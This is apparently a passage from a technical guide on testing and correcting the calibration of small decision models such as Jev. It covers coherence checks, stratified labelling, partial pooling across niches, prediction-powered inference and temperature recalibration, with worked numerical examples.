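A failure on stated odds can matter in its own right for anyone whose inputs contain odds, such as insurance notes or weather reports. Zhou and colleagues turned the probabilities into decisions at five thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and counted a decision as wrong if the exact probability would have led to the opposite one. A rule that ignored the text and gave every option the same probability was wrong 13.9% of the time over the bags and two similar sets of questions. gpt-6-luna was wrong 0.1% of the time with yes/no questions and 16.5% with Choice. Three of the 13 systems did worse than the rule with both question types.

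Most inputs don't contain odds. In ordinary classification, a careful reader can usually find the right label, and the probability has to reflect the chance that the system has misread the text. With a bag of tokens, the system reads the text correctly and has to turn counts into a proportion. A system might do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other. Harder token problems also test arithmetic, and *JEV versus LLMs* notes that TypeSafe lists poor counting and weaker answers to multi-step questions among Jev's known failures.

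The link appears weak. On the bags, Jev 1.13's yes/no answers were about six times as accurate as its Choice answers. But on the public datasets that Deußer and colleagues assembled, Choice had a lower pooled ECE than single yes/no questions. The tasks and measures differ, so the comparison is rough.

Zhou and colleagues replaced each Choice distribution with the yes/no probabilities divided by their sum, which lowered the error of 10 of the 13 systems on the bags. The same change raised the error of five systems on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, so that the spread of their answers can serve as the target. For four systems, the better question type differed between kinds of text even among the synthetic tasks.

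General language models also have trouble with stated odds. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* reports that models that excel at coding and reasoning still fail to assign proportional probabilities, and cites some evidence that this bias doesn't necessarily carry over to longer generated text. A failure on stated odds is therefore a certain error on that question and a reason to test the niche, but it is a poor guide to the size of the niche's calibration error. Success is also a poor guide, since gpt-6-luna's near-perfect yes/no answers may show only that it can divide 12 by 20.

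### Answers that have to fit together

Coherence checks can use inputs from the system's own domain. The system answers several logically related questions about the same input, and the check tests whether its answers obey the rules of probability. Suppose a spam filter gives a probability of 0.7 to "this message is spam" and 0.5 to "this message is not spam". The true probabilities add up to 1, but the filter's add up to 1.2, so its two errors total at least 0.2. At least one answer is off by 0.1 or more, though the check doesn't show which.

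The same reasoning works for longer lists. If each ticket belongs to exactly one of four support teams, the correct probabilities for the teams must total 1. If separate yes/no questions about the teams return 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the total is 1.3, so the four errors add up to at least 0.3, or 0.075 on average. Zhou and colleagues give the general rule that when the answers for k options have a total that differs from 1 by D, their average error is at least D/k. When they asked gpt-6-luna about each colour as a separate two-way Choice ("the token is red" or "the token is another colour"), the total of the four answers differed from 1 by 1.76 on average, so the average error was at least 0.44.

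Coherent answers can still be very wrong. A filter that gives every message 0.9 for spam and 0.1 for not spam passes the check every time. If only 20% of the messages are spam, both numbers are off by 0.7. Choice probabilities add up to 1 by construction, but choice questions were still the worst of Jev's three question types on Sys1Cal-v1.

A system can also be incoherent and calibrated. Suppose two messages have true spam probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. When asked whether they are spam, a filter returns 0.7 for both, which is calibrated because 0.7 is the average. When asked whether they are genuine, it returns 0.4 and 0.2, which are exactly right. The two answers add up to 1.1 for the first message and 0.9 for the second, when both totals should be 1, yet the filter is calibrated on both questions. Incoherence implies miscalibration only if the totals are too high or too low on average.

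### How coherent Jev is

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports such checks on Jev 1.13, using 100 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI and 60 research abstracts. Each item has three possible labels, and Jev was told that exactly one applies. For the sentence pairs, the labels are entailment (the second sentence must be true), neutral and contradiction. Jev answered ten questions about each item. For each label X, it was asked whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is one of the other two. The tenth question was which label applies.

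Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. Variation between identical requests alone would have produced a gap of only about 0.013. The gap was largest when Jev's probability for X was between 0.3 and 0.7, where it averaged 0.142. It averaged 0.018 when that probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

The three separate answers to "is the label X?" added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Here the check does measure miscalibration. Exactly one label applies to each item, so a third of these 480 statements are true, whatever the right labels are. Jev's average probability for them was 0.380, which is 0.047 too high. Its ECE on these questions must be at least 0.047, and nobody had to label an item to find that out. (People make the same mistake. Psychologists have found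 that judgments of a statement and its negation add up to about 1, while judgments of three or more alternatives add up to more.)

Jev did better than an ordinary language model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the same questions. When Li and colleagues read Qwen's token probabilities, the total differed from 1 by 0.293, and the model answered no to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When Qwen stated its probabilities in the reply, the total differed from 1 by 0.122.

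A statement also can't be more probable than anything it implies. For example, "neutral" implies "not contradiction", so the probability of "neutral" can't exceed that of "not contradiction". Jev's probabilities broke rules of this kind by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks.

Wording explains some of these results. "Not entailment" and "either neutral or contradiction" mean the same thing here, but Jev's probabilities for such pairs differed by 0.060 on average, about the size of the negation error. TypeSafe also lists double negatives among Jev's weaknesses, and "not contradiction" is close to a double negative. Leaving out such labels lowered the negation error only to 0.057.

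TypeSafe doesn't guarantee in its documentation that separate answers will be consistent with each other, and it advises users not to reuse a threshold from one question type for another. Jev's yes/no and Choice probabilities for the same label differed by 0.091. Rescaling the yes/no probabilities to sum to 1 didn't bring them closer to the Choice probabilities, so the two types differ by more than a constant factor.

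Almeida's announcement claims that Jev "returns similar answers for similar inputs", which anyone can test by rewording a request or reversing the order of its options. If two versions with the same meaning get 0.6 and 0.8, at least one score is off by at least 0.1. Sending the same request twice also shows how much the scores vary when nothing changes.

Checking whether a system's answers total 1 can reveal a problem, but it isn't much use for choosing between question types. Zhou and colleagues compared yes/no questions with two-way Choices about each option, and for each of nine systems picked the type whose answers came closer to a total of 1. The average error on ChaosNLI was 0.184, the same as using yes/no questions for every system. Using the human judgments to pick the better type would have given 0.176.

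### Lower confidence on easier questions

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. If the question names the director, only the second step is left, so a system should be at least as confident. The paper measures confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agree. Its main model, a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, was less confident on the easier version 31% of the time.

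They also applied the rule for conjunctions to two-step answers. The full answer is right if both steps are right, so its probability should equal the probability of the first step times that of the second given the first. The model's confidence differed from this product by 0.257 on average. Its confidence also differed by 0.163 between two paraphrases of the same factual question.

The 31% overstates the incoherence for two reasons. The first is sampling noise. If the true share of agreeing answers were 0.5 for both versions, the easier version would still have the lower observed share in about four out of ten comparisons with 16 samples per version.

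A drop in confidence between the two-step question and its easier version can also be rational. Suppose a model is 95% confident that Anna Berg directed a film and has no doubt about where Berg was born. Asked where the film's director was born, it should be 95% confident in its answer. If the director was actually Carl Lind, about whom the model has little information, the easier version asks where Lind was born, and a confidence of 20% is consistent with the earlier 95%. Matta and colleagues treat the second question as easier in every case, but that holds only if the model had the right director in mind.

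The results for other kinds of confidence are probably more useful to a tester. The model's stated probabilities and those from the P(True) method were nearly always close to 1. Such scores rarely break the rule for easier questions (as little as 4.9% of the time), and they pass the product test because 1 × 1 = 1. But the model assigned probabilities near 1 to several different answers to the same question. The sum of the stated probabilities across different answers differed from 1 by 5.1 on average. Uninformative scores can easily pass a single coherence check, so testers need to combine several.

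### Agreement with a larger model

A tester without labels can also compare a small system with a larger and presumably better one. TypeSafe did this when it launched Jev. *Typed Decision Models* notes that the company published no results on public benchmarks and instead compared Jev, on its own workflows, with the average answer of two frontier models. paddo (2026), in *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, names them as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, and objects that the comparison measures agreement, not correctness. TypeSafe published no calibration curve at launch, so agreement with these two models was the main evidence available.

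The value of agreement with a larger model depends on that model's own errors. If, on average, a small system's probabilities differ from the larger model's by 0.08, and the larger model's differ from the true probabilities by 0.05, the small system's average error can be anything from 0.03 to 0.13. Agreement would be an excellent measure of the small system's error if the larger model's error were close to zero, but checking that requires labels.

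Treating a larger model's answers as correct labels can distort a reliability diagram in either direction. In the running example, the small system gave 400 yes/no answers a score of 0.9, and 340 of them (85%) were right. Suppose the larger model answers the same 400 questions and gets 360 right. The small system's measured accuracy then depends on how many of the larger model's 40 errors it also makes.

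| Errors that both systems make | Answers on which they agree | How a score of 0.9 looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 (expected if errors are independent) | 312 (78%) | Badly overconfident |
| 30 | 360 (90%) | Perfectly calibrated |
| 40 | 380 (95%) | Underconfident |

The small system is overconfident by five points in every row. Independent errors make this overconfidence look worse than it is, and shared errors hide it.

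Language models share errors. *Jev-ToM* (2026) cites a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which Jev and larger models, all grading answers against a rubric, made some of the same mistakes, so passing Jev's uncertain cases to the larger models helped less than it might have. Apollo Research (2026) found that models from one developer, especially Anthropic's, can judge very similarly, and recommends combining models from different providers. Its reference scores also came from a group of models, so it advises reading its results as calibration against that reference, not as truth. TypeSafe's two reference models come from different developers, which helps, but averaging them can't remove a mistake that both make. If both make a common misreading of an ambiguous label, Jev may well make it too.

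The larger model's probabilities may also be worse calibrated than the small system's, as Fable 5.1's were in Rafe and Das's test on police reports. A tester who treated Fable's probabilities as correct would have counted some of Fable's errors against Jev.

Disagreement between two systems is more informative than agreement. If they give the same statement 0.9 and 0.5, at least one of them is off by 0.2 or more, and a person can check that case first. paddo used Jev to judge 9,081 uncertain matches between a shop's products and its competitors' listings, for 32 cents. Only one match already had a human decision, in which a reviewer had accepted two rolls of different widths as the same product. Jev gave that match a probability of 0.06, and paddo checked the pair and agreed with Jev. One such case doesn't test calibration, and neither do the 50 verdicts that paddo then read by hand. A larger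 model's answers can still be useful as cheap provisional labels if people check enough of them to estimate their error rate.

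## Spending a small number of labels across many niches

Measuring a niche's calibration error takes labels from that niche. Testing a single score takes roughly 300, and few users can pay for that many in every niche. Suppose a company uses Jev to route support tickets in eight languages for five products, or 40 niches, and can afford 2,000 labels. An even split gives each niche 50, too few to judge any niche from its own labels alone. The company can do better by carefully choosing which tickets to label and by using results from all the niches to interpret each niche's labels.

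### Fixing the test in advance

The company should first freeze the question type, wording, list of options and model version it is testing. *Typed Decision Models* warns that hosted models may change while keeping the same name, so the company should request an exact version and store the version identifier returned with each answer, as Rafe and Das did in their audit of crash reports.

Next it defines the niches, still without seeing any results. If 40 perfectly calibrated niches each have 50 labels and an accuracy of 90%, the worst-looking one will seem overconfident by about nine points through luck alone. Someone who defines niches after seeing the labels will tend to pick out such flukes. A niche also has to be recognisable when a ticket arrives, as one defined by language or product is. Nobody could apply a correction to "tickets that confused our staff", because the confusion is only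 known later.

The tickets should come at random from recent traffic, because examples written for the test are usually cleaner than real ones. Labellers should read the same definitions of the options as the system does, but they shouldn't see its answer or score, since a labeller who sees "billing, 0.97" will be inclined to agree. Rafe and Das gave their coders the criteria word for word and hid Jev's scores, the official form and the other coders' answers. The coders agreed on 99.0% of the accounts' questions, and the median judgment took 7.4 seconds.

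### Choosing which cases to label

The company can score every ticket before labeling any, then divide each niche into score ranges and decide how many tickets to label in each range.

A simple random sample would contain few uncertain scores. In the crash audit, fewer than 3% of accounts scored between 0.3 and 0.7 on any one question, so 400 random accounts would have included at most about 12 per question. Rafe and Das cut the scores at 0.05, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95 and aimed for 30 to 40 accounts in each of the five ranges for every question. For each account, the coders answered every question that Jev had scored at 0.05 or more, plus three randomly chosen lower-scoring questions so the audit could catch factors that Jev had missed.

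Rare answers are another reason to sample by score. If yes is the right answer in 2.7% of cases, a random sample needs about 740 labels to find 20 yes cases. Han and colleagues count the effort of this search separately, on top of the labels needed for each class. Sampling more heavily from the high scores finds yes cases sooner, provided the scores rank cases well.

Suppose one niche has 10,000 tickets, and the company labels 100 from each of three ranges.

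| Probability of the chosen answer | Tickets | Labels | Average score | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 or more | 7,000 | 100 | 0.98 | 96 |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | 2,000 | 100 | 0.85 | 75 |
| Below 0.70 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.55 | 50 |

Giving each range the same number of labels is easy to plan but not the most efficient choice. To estimate the niche's overall accuracy as precisely as possible, the company should allocate labels in proportion to each range's number of tickets times the standard deviation of the outcome, √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy)). That would divide the 300 labels into about 150, 95 and 55. The uncertain tickets get more labels per ticket, but the confident range still gets the most in total because it is so large. If an error above 0.95 costs five times as much because no person checks those tickets, the best split for estimating the total cost of errors also multiplies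 each range's proportion by its cost per error, which gives about 250, 32 and 18.

The accuracies in this rule are guesses until the labels exist. Using the system's own scores as guesses would be a mistake, because a badly overconfident system that scores everything at 0.99 would get almost no labels where they are most needed. A minimum of perhaps 30 labels per range protects against this.

### Undoing the unequal sampling

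The 300 labelled tickets don't have the same mix of scores as the niche. Of the 300, 221 were right, or 73.7%, but the niche's accuracy is much higher because most of its tickets are in the top range. The remedy is to give each labelled ticket a weight equal to the number of tickets it represents, which is the number of tickets in its range divided by the number labelled. The weights here are 70, 20 and 10. The average of any quantity z over the niche is then

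(sum of w × z over the labelled cases) / (sum of w over the labelled cases)

where w is the case's weight. Statisticians call this the Hájek estimator. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the result is (70 × 96 + 20 × 75 + 10 × 50) / 10,000 = 87.2%. If z is the score minus that outcome, the result is the average overconfidence, 3.9 points. Without the weights it would have been 5.7.

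A reliability diagram for this niche needs no weights, because every ticket within a range had the same chance of selection. If the company pools niches that it sampled at different rates, it needs weights even among tickets with the same score. For example, if it labelled a tenth of the Finnish tickets but only a hundredth of the English ones, each English label has to count ten times as much as a Finnish one.

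Unequal weights again lower the effective number of cases. Rafe and Das's largest weight was 189 times the smallest, which cut the effective number from 2,416 to about 1,265, but they got enough uncertain scores to work with. One account could supply up to 16 judgments, which aren't independent, so they computed intervals by repeatedly redrawing whole accounts and recalculating the results. A company whose customers often send several tickets about one problem should redraw whole customers in the same way.

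### Labels that come only from human review

Many companies already get free labels because they send low-scoring cases to staff and record their decisions. Those labels contain no information about the cases the system handled alone.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* shows how much reviewers can miss by checking only low-confidence verdicts. Across 4,850 judgments from three benchmarks, Jev gave 3,744 verdicts a probability of at least 0.9. These matched the benchmark's label 94.7% of the time, and the other 1,106 matched 67.7% of the time. Reviewers who checked only the verdicts below 0.9 would have seen about 360 disagreements with the labels and missed about 200. Many of those 200 were mistakes in the labels, but reviewers could have found that out only by checking the confident verdicts. Estimating Jev's accuracy from the reviewed cases alone would also have given 68%, when it was 89% overall.

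Confident errors can be much more common in one niche than in another. The same study asked Jev to choose the better of two answers to a prompt. Among pairs it scored between 0.90 and 0.95, Jev was wrong on 7 of 136 (5%) when both answers had the same style, and on 26 of 151 (17%) when the worse answer was more elaborately written. A company that reviewed only scores below 0.9 would have missed this difference.

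The company has to send a random sample of confident cases to people, because a curve fitted to scores below 0.9 isn't reliable above it. If 40,000 tickets a month clear the threshold, checking 1% of them gives 400 labels, each with a weight of 100, while each ticket reviewed for scoring below the threshold has a weight of 1. The reviewers shouldn't know which tickets belong to the random check.

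### Borrowing information for small niches

With 20 labels, a niche's estimated gap is mostly noise. The health-data study *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) points out that separate estimates for many groups can exaggerate the differences between them, especially when the groups are small. Partial pooling reduces this by moving each niche's estimate towards the average of all niches, and moves it further when the niche has fewer labels:

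pooled gap = overall gap + τ² / (τ² + s²) × (niche's own gap − overall gap)

Here s is the standard error of the niche's own gap, and τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps across niches. To estimate τ, the company subtracts the average sampling variance from the variance of the observed gaps and takes the square root. If the observed gaps in the 40 niches have a standard deviation of 0.10 and a typical standard error of 0.08, τ is √(0.0100 − 0.0064) = 0.06.

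Suppose about 85% of answers scored 0.9 are right overall, a gap of 0.05, but only 70% are right in two niches.

| Niche | Labels | Own gap | Standard error | Share of the difference kept | Pooled gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finnish, one product | 20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 26% | 0.09 |
| English, one product | 500 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 90% | 0.18 |

Both niches looked equally bad, but according to the formula, most of the Finnish result is due to chance. The true Finnish gap probably lies between −0.01 and 0.19, compared with 0.15 to 0.22 for the English niche, so the company should label more Finnish tickets before trusting a threshold there.

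If Finnish really is much worse than the other languages, the pooling formula will understate the problem until more labels arrive. Pooling is safest when the niches are similar, so a company should probably pool Jev's multiple-choice questions separately from its yes/no questions, because the errors went in different directions. The company also has to pool signed gaps rather than ECEs, because sampling noise inflates ECEs.

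The same idea works for recalibration. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) fitted a correction curve for each group, either separately or with a shared structure that pulled the curves together. The two approaches usually did about equally well for comparing a classifier's accuracy between groups, but the shared structure avoided the occasional catastrophic errors that came from fitting the curves separately.

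### What to claim about a niche without labels

Suppose the company adds Portuguese next month and has no labels for it. The best guess for its gap is the overall gap, 0.05, but the range has to include the variation between niches:

overall gap ± 2 × √(τ² + standard error of the overall gap²)

With 40 tested niches, this gives roughly −0.08 to 0.18. More labels in the existing niches would barely narrow the range, because nearly all of its width comes from τ.

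The range is valid only if the new niche is like a random draw from the same collection as the tested ones. On the reading test in 122 language varieties, Deußer and colleagues found that Jev was at least 90% accurate in 71 of them but got most questions wrong in Nigerian Fulfulde. A range calculated from eight widely spoken languages could not be relied on for Fulfulde. If the company can't test every niche, it should choose which ones to test at random, because a range from only the biggest niches applies only to big niches.

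The formula assumes roughly bell-shaped variation, but real errors can be more lopsided, as Jev's were across the 22 multiple-choice datasets. A simpler method uses only the ranking of datasets by ECE. If a new dataset is equally likely to take any place in the order, the chance that it is worse than all 22 is 1 in 23, or about 4%. Under that assumption, a user could say with 96% confidence that Jev's ECE on the new dataset won't exceed 0.279, the worst of the 22, but this bound is too loose to be much use. Variation across datasets can be large even when the pooled result looks good. *Typed Decision Models* cites a study of Jev as a detector of misbehaviour by AI systems, in which the pooled ECE was 0.047 but the median across benchmarks was 0.168.

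### Labels from a stronger model, corrected by people

A stronger model can label thousands of tickets cheaply, but its mistakes distort the result. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to measure that distortion and subtract it. For the accuracy of answers scored 0.9, the estimate is

(share that the stronger model marks right, over many answers) − (average of the model's mark minus the human's mark, over a few answers)

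where a mark is 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

Suppose the stronger model checks 5,000 such answers and marks 88% right. People label a random 200 of the same kind. The model wrongly approves 5% of these and wrongly rejects 2%, so it overestimates accuracy by 3 points, and the corrected estimate is 85%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average however bad the stronger model is, because the human labels measure the model's errors directly. These include mistakes that both models make, which comparing the two models would miss.

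The gain in precision depends on how often the model and the people disagree. The variance of the estimate is the variance of the model's marks divided by 5,000, plus the variance of the differences divided by 200. With 7% disagreement, the standard error is 0.019, compared with 0.025 for the human labels alone, so the 200 human labels give about the same precision as 350 would without the model. With 15% disagreement, the standard error would be 0.028, worse than with the human labels alone. The break-even point in this example is only about 12% because 85% of the answers are right, so even a program that marked every answer right would disagree with people just 15% of the time.

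Improved versions choose from the data how much weight to give the model's marks, so poor marks do less damage, but the marks still have to be on the right scale. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) estimated how often people preferred each language model's answers. With 100 human labels, the mean squared error was 0.0014 from those labels alone and 0.495 from the basic prediction-powered method, because the automatic evaluator's scores were badly scaled. Linear recalibration brought the error down to 0.0014, only about 2% lower than with human labels alone.

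*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compared model judges with workers' ratings, also found no reliable gain. Its estimates were typically no more precise than those from human labels alone, and its intervals were wider at every budget. A company should therefore measure disagreement on its first 100 or so human labels before it pays for thousands of model labels. The human labels must be a random sample of the niche or be weighted correctly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods also assume a sampling plan fixed in advance, so choosing the next ticket based on earlier labels requires a special version.

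### Recalibrating with few labels

Fitting a temperature or a Platt correction tests a system's calibration and can help correct it. If the best temperature is clearly above 1, the system was overconfident. The correction is probably worth keeping if it improves the scores on labelled cases that weren't used to fit it.

One firm's small test suggests that few labels can be enough. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, ran Jev on public data with 77 possible intents. Over 50 random splits, a temperature fitted on 50 labels cut the median ECE on the remaining messages by about a third, from 0.092 to 0.059. Using 400 labels lowered it only to 0.058, which suggests that the remaining error was partly sampling noise and partly error that a single temperature can't correct. For instance, Jev gave the right intent a probability of exactly zero in 6.2% of the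 messages, which no temperature can change.

The test covers one dataset and reports medians, so it doesn't show how far off the temperature can be when fitted on an unlucky set of 50 labels. For a rough estimate, suppose a system gives each of a set of yes/no answers a confidence of 0.9, and 85% of them are correct. The ideal temperature, 1.27, turns 0.9 into 0.85. A temperature fitted on 50 labels will typically turn 0.9 into a value between 0.72 and 0.92, and one fitted on 400 labels will typically give between 0.81 and 0.88. Fitting on 50 labels can therefore reduce a large calibration error but may make a small one worse.

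The number of wrong answers matters more than the number of labels, because a sample with few errors contains little information about confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* fitted a temperature for ordinary preference questions on 64 pairs of answers, of which Jev probably got only five or six wrong. The fitted temperature of 0.65 sharpened the scores and raised log loss on new pairs from 0.192 to 0.216. On a harder benchmark, a temperature of 2.15 fitted on 32 pairs also raised log loss, from 0.449 to 0.475. The correction helped only on a test of factual accuracy, where a temperature of 4.45 lowered log loss from 0.496 to 0.304.

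Platt scaling needs more labels than temperature scaling, including enough of both yes and no, so Rafe and Das used a pooled correction for questions with fewer than 20 yes labels. Some developers limit the damage from small samples with fixed rules. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) fits one temperature for the whole model, then adjusts it for each question type that has at least ten calibration questions, within limits of 0.5 and 5. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) raises any temperature below 1 to 1, so that recalibration never makes the scores more extreme. This rule would have prevented the sharpening in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. Partial pooling is a more flexible way to limit the damage, since it can pull each niche's temperature towards the common one.

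The company should check the result with more than one measure. In *OmniDecisionBench* (2026), a fitted temperature lowered Jev 1.14's log loss but raised its ECE. Log loss penalises confident errors heavily, so a few of them can cause the fit to make scores less confident even when those scores were mostly right.

Even a successful correction may leave a lot of error. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), temperature scaling lowered ECE for nearly every model and task, but the decision models still had ECEs of 0.031 to 0.105 on social-science tasks. Some of the fitted temperatures reached the highest value allowed, because the scores contained so little information on those tasks that the best correction was to flatten them almost completely.

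### Whether a correction carries over to another task

If one temperature worked everywhere, a company could fit it on public data without labeling its own. In an encouraging 2023 result for CLIP, Levine and colleagues found that the best temperature for a given version of the model was nearly the same on datasets with 10, 100 and 397 classes.

The 2026 results for decision models are less encouraging. *JEV-as-a-Judge* found that the best temperature for a single version of Jev ranged from 0.65 to 4.45 across three tasks, all of which involved judging other models' answers. *Narrow Decision Models* fitted a temperature on artificial multiple-choice questions. This cut ECE from 0.188 to 0.033 on other questions of the same kind, but raised log loss from 0.123 to 0.232 on a public dataset of requests to a virtual assistant. A likely reason for the difference between CLIP and decision models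 is that CLIP multiplies every cosine by the same factor of 100, so its scores tend to be too extreme in the same way everywhere, while a decision model's overconfidence depends more on how hard the task is.

A shared temperature also can't fix two niches with opposite errors, as *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* acknowledges about its own method.

Thresholds have the same problem. *JEV-as-a-Judge* used 96 labelled pairs, 64 from an easier benchmark and 32 from a harder one, to choose a threshold below which a stronger model would take over from Jev. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger model, the chosen threshold was 0.7. On new pairs, the combination was 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on the easier benchmark but 4.8 points less accurate on the harder one.

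CalibFormer, a small network trained to correct the confidence of other models, needs only the labelled examples in the user's prompt (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, October 2026). The language model predicts the label of each example in turn, given the labels of the earlier ones. CalibFormer uses these predictions, including how confident the model was and whether it was right, to estimate the probability that the model's answer to the user's question is right. It does not receive the text itself, which helps it work on unfamiliar subjects. Adding a representation of the text raised its average ECE from 0.054 to 0.085.

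They trained it on three language models and ten tasks, then tested it on four other models and eight other tasks. The table shows average ECEs with randomly selected examples in the prompt. Gemini was tested on only four of the tasks, with five to eight examples in the prompt.

| Model | No correction | Temperature fitted on the same examples | CalibFormer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
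| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |

CalibFormer probably does well with so few labels because it learned during training what miscalibration usually looks like, so a handful of examples only has to show which pattern applies. This resembles partial pooling, with the other tasks in place of the other niches. It can't be used strictly zero-shot, because someone has to label the examples. It also has no theoretical guarantee, and it can slightly hurt a system that is already well calibrated. On one task, CalibFormer raised Qwen's ECE from 0.049 to 0.054, compared with 0.070 for the fitted temperature. Dhar and colleagues didn't test a typed decision model, so CalibFormer's value for Jev is unknown.

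### Testing again after an update

A new model version makes the old calibration results unreliable, but the old labels remain useful because a ticket's correct label doesn't depend on the model. The company can send its labelled tickets to the new version for a few cents and compare the two sets of scores, as long as it hasn't used those tickets to choose the wording or the threshold. If it has, it should test on labelled tickets it kept aside.

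Comparing both versions on the same tickets makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the new version is tested on 300 tickets and gets 12 wrong that the old version got right, and 5 right that the old version got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by 7/300, or 2.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the company had tested each version on a different 300 tickets, with accuracy near 80%, the standard error would have been 3.3 points.

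Some answers change even without an update, so the company should first send the same tickets to the old version twice. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reran 100 four-way choices after four days and got the same answer on 99, with an average total variation distance of 0.02 between the two runs' probabilities. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which tested three families of models used as graders, the share of verdicts that flipped was 12, 35 and 14 percentage points higher after a version change than between runs of the same version.

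That study proposes keeping a fixed set of cases, spread over the range of scores, to tell whether a new version judges worse or only uses a different scale. A shifted scale needs only recalibration. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the results on 48 such cases pointed to recalibration. The researchers chose the cut-offs by convention and present them as a demonstration, and 48 cases are enough to detect only large changes.

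The tickets can change even if the model doesn't. A company can compare the mix of scores, languages and products each month without labels, but it needs fresh labels to detect a change in the right answers. It can get them by continuing to check a random sample of confident tickets. A moderate change in how common each class is may not require a new threshold. In the resampling experiments of *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, the error rate among answers above a fixed threshold rose only from 20.5% to 20.9% on financial news and from 3.1% to 3.9% on a set of questions sorted by type. A new product or a new kind of customer is a better reason to use the next batch of labels.
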